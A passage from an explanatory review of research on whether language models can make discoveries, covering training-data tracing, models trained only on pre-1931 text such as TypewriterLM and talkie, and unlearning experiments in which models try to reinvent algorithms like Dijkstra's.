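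This counts against the crudest version of the narrow-training explanation, in which a model looks up a stored answer. It fits a milder version rather well, because documents that mattered for one type of reasoning mostly didn't matter for another. The models' practice with slopes helped them mainly with slopes.

Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that the opposite reading is possible, because their 2.5 billion tokens were a small sample and the models might have relied on rare documents outside it. They think this is unlikely for such easy arithmetic, especially since the documents they found were so relevant. They also ignored the effect of fine-tuning and treated the attention layers, which move information between words, as fixed.

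To help settle the present dispute, researchers would need to trace a different kind of output, such as an agent's decision to abandon a failing chemistry experiment, to the training documents that influenced it. If those documents showed people changing course in many fields, rather than just chemists doing so, that would suggest a general agency skill. But ranking all the training documents for even one question would take about as much computation as pretraining, and much of an agent's behaviour comes from RL, which this study didn't trace. Outsiders also lack the training data of the leading models.

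### Training on texts from before a discovery

A model trained only on text from 1911 or earlier can't have memorised general relativity. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether such a model could discover the theory, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal version, in which a committee picks a historical breakthrough and assembles everything known before it and nothing later.

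Telling a modern model to forget what came later can't produce the same effect. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that such instructions don't reliably remove the knowledge. The model has to be trained on old texts from the start, and several groups have now trained such models.

| Model | Latest texts | Parameters | Easy school science questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 37% |
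| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 56% |
| Qwen3-4B, for comparison | 2025 | 4 billion | 77% |

*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces TypewriterLM and reports its scores. The model missed more than half of the easy questions, on which guessing would get about 25% right. A model this weak would not derive general relativity under either explanation, so its failure to do so would not help separate them.

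Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, suggest testing their model, talkie, on inventions it can't have read about, such as Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent and Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. They don't report having done so. They did test whether models trained on pre-1931 text could write Python code after seeing a few examples. With 100 tries per problem, the models solved some, but only with one-line programs or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie saw a function that encoded a message by shifting each letter five places, and wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

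This is a small success at something with no precedent in the training data. The models trained on old text did far worse than models of the same design trained on the web, which contains a lot of code, but they improved slowly as they got larger. The narrow-training explanation predicts the gap, but the improvement with size is weak evidence against its strongest form.

Later knowledge also leaks into models trained on old text, because some old books have modern introductions and some records are misdated. For example, talkie has picked up facts about Roosevelt's presidency and the division of Germany after the war. TypewriterLM's developers tried to limit this leakage by allowing its practice answers almost no words beyond those in the historical source. Scanning old print also introduces errors. When Levine and colleagues trained on uncorrected scans, computation was only 30% as effective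 as when they trained on human transcriptions.

The developer of GPT-1900 has come closest to attempting a rediscovery. According to the model's public description, *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, RL trained it to reason about observations that nineteenth-century physics couldn't explain, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. This version scored 0.58 on the developer's own physics test. But someone who knew the answer chose the observations, whereas a physicist in 1900 had to work out which of many oddities mattered.

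Researchers could test the two explanations using a good enough model trained only on old text, which could not have read about later discoveries. They could train one copy on long projects in subjects known at the time and give another copy more short exercises in physics, then show both the evidence that preceded a discovery. Better results from the first copy would favour the agency explanation. Nearly every physicist of 1911 failed to find general relativity, so a single failure by a model would mean little, and the test would need many smaller discoveries.

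There may be too little old text for this. Levine and colleagues estimate that they can collect well over a trillion tokens, enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, but much stronger models still write papers that experts reject.

### Making a modern model forget

A method that takes less compute starts with a modern model and removes its knowledge of one discovery, a process called unlearning. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, did this for 20 classic algorithms, including Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. They used reinforcement learning to reward readable answers that revealed nothing about the algorithm. They then gave each model 128 attempts at a programming problem that required a solution as efficient as the removed algorithm.

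All three models failed on nine of the 20 algorithms. Before unlearning, the two reasoning models could solve almost all of the problems. The researchers also tried giving the models hints, either a general one about the approach or a step-by-step description.

| Model | Reinvented with no hint | With a general hint | With step-by-step hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 10 of 20 | 13 | 20 |
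| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6 | 9 | 16 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 11 | 14 | 20 |

The researchers also tested the effect of supplying one agency skill, persistence, separately. After repeated failures, the models wrote less and less and then gave up. When a second copy of the same model commented on each failed program, they kept going and succeeded more often, but in this comparison they didn't reinvent any algorithm that had been out of reach before. Hints about the subject, by contrast, widened the range of what the models could do. This pattern fits the narrow-training explanation better than the agency explanation.

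The evidence has weaknesses. A step-by-step description reveals most of the algorithm, so the three extra algorithms that each model found with a general hint are stronger evidence. The commenting copy had the same knowledge removed as the model it was helping, and a better monitor might have helped more. Difficulty could also explain the pattern, because the models reinvented 11 of the 12 algorithms with low difficulty ratings and none of the six with higher ones. Unlearning is also imperfect, so some of the successes may come from knowledge that remained.

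In another test, Zhao and colleagues left the model's weights unchanged and blocked it from writing words associated with the algorithm's name. Recovery fell by between 19% and 39%. A model that worked the method out for itself shouldn't need to know its name, although people also think less clearly when they have to avoid a word.

*Unlearning as Ablation* (2025) proposes a stricter test, which is to remove a result from a model along with everything that gives it away, then ask the model to derive it again, with an automatic checker verifying the answer. For Dijkstra's algorithm, that would mean deleting the many textbook variations and solved exercises built on it. It would be hard to know where to stop, because researchers would have to delete enough that the model can't piece the answer together from what remains, without also deleting things that Dijkstra himself knew.
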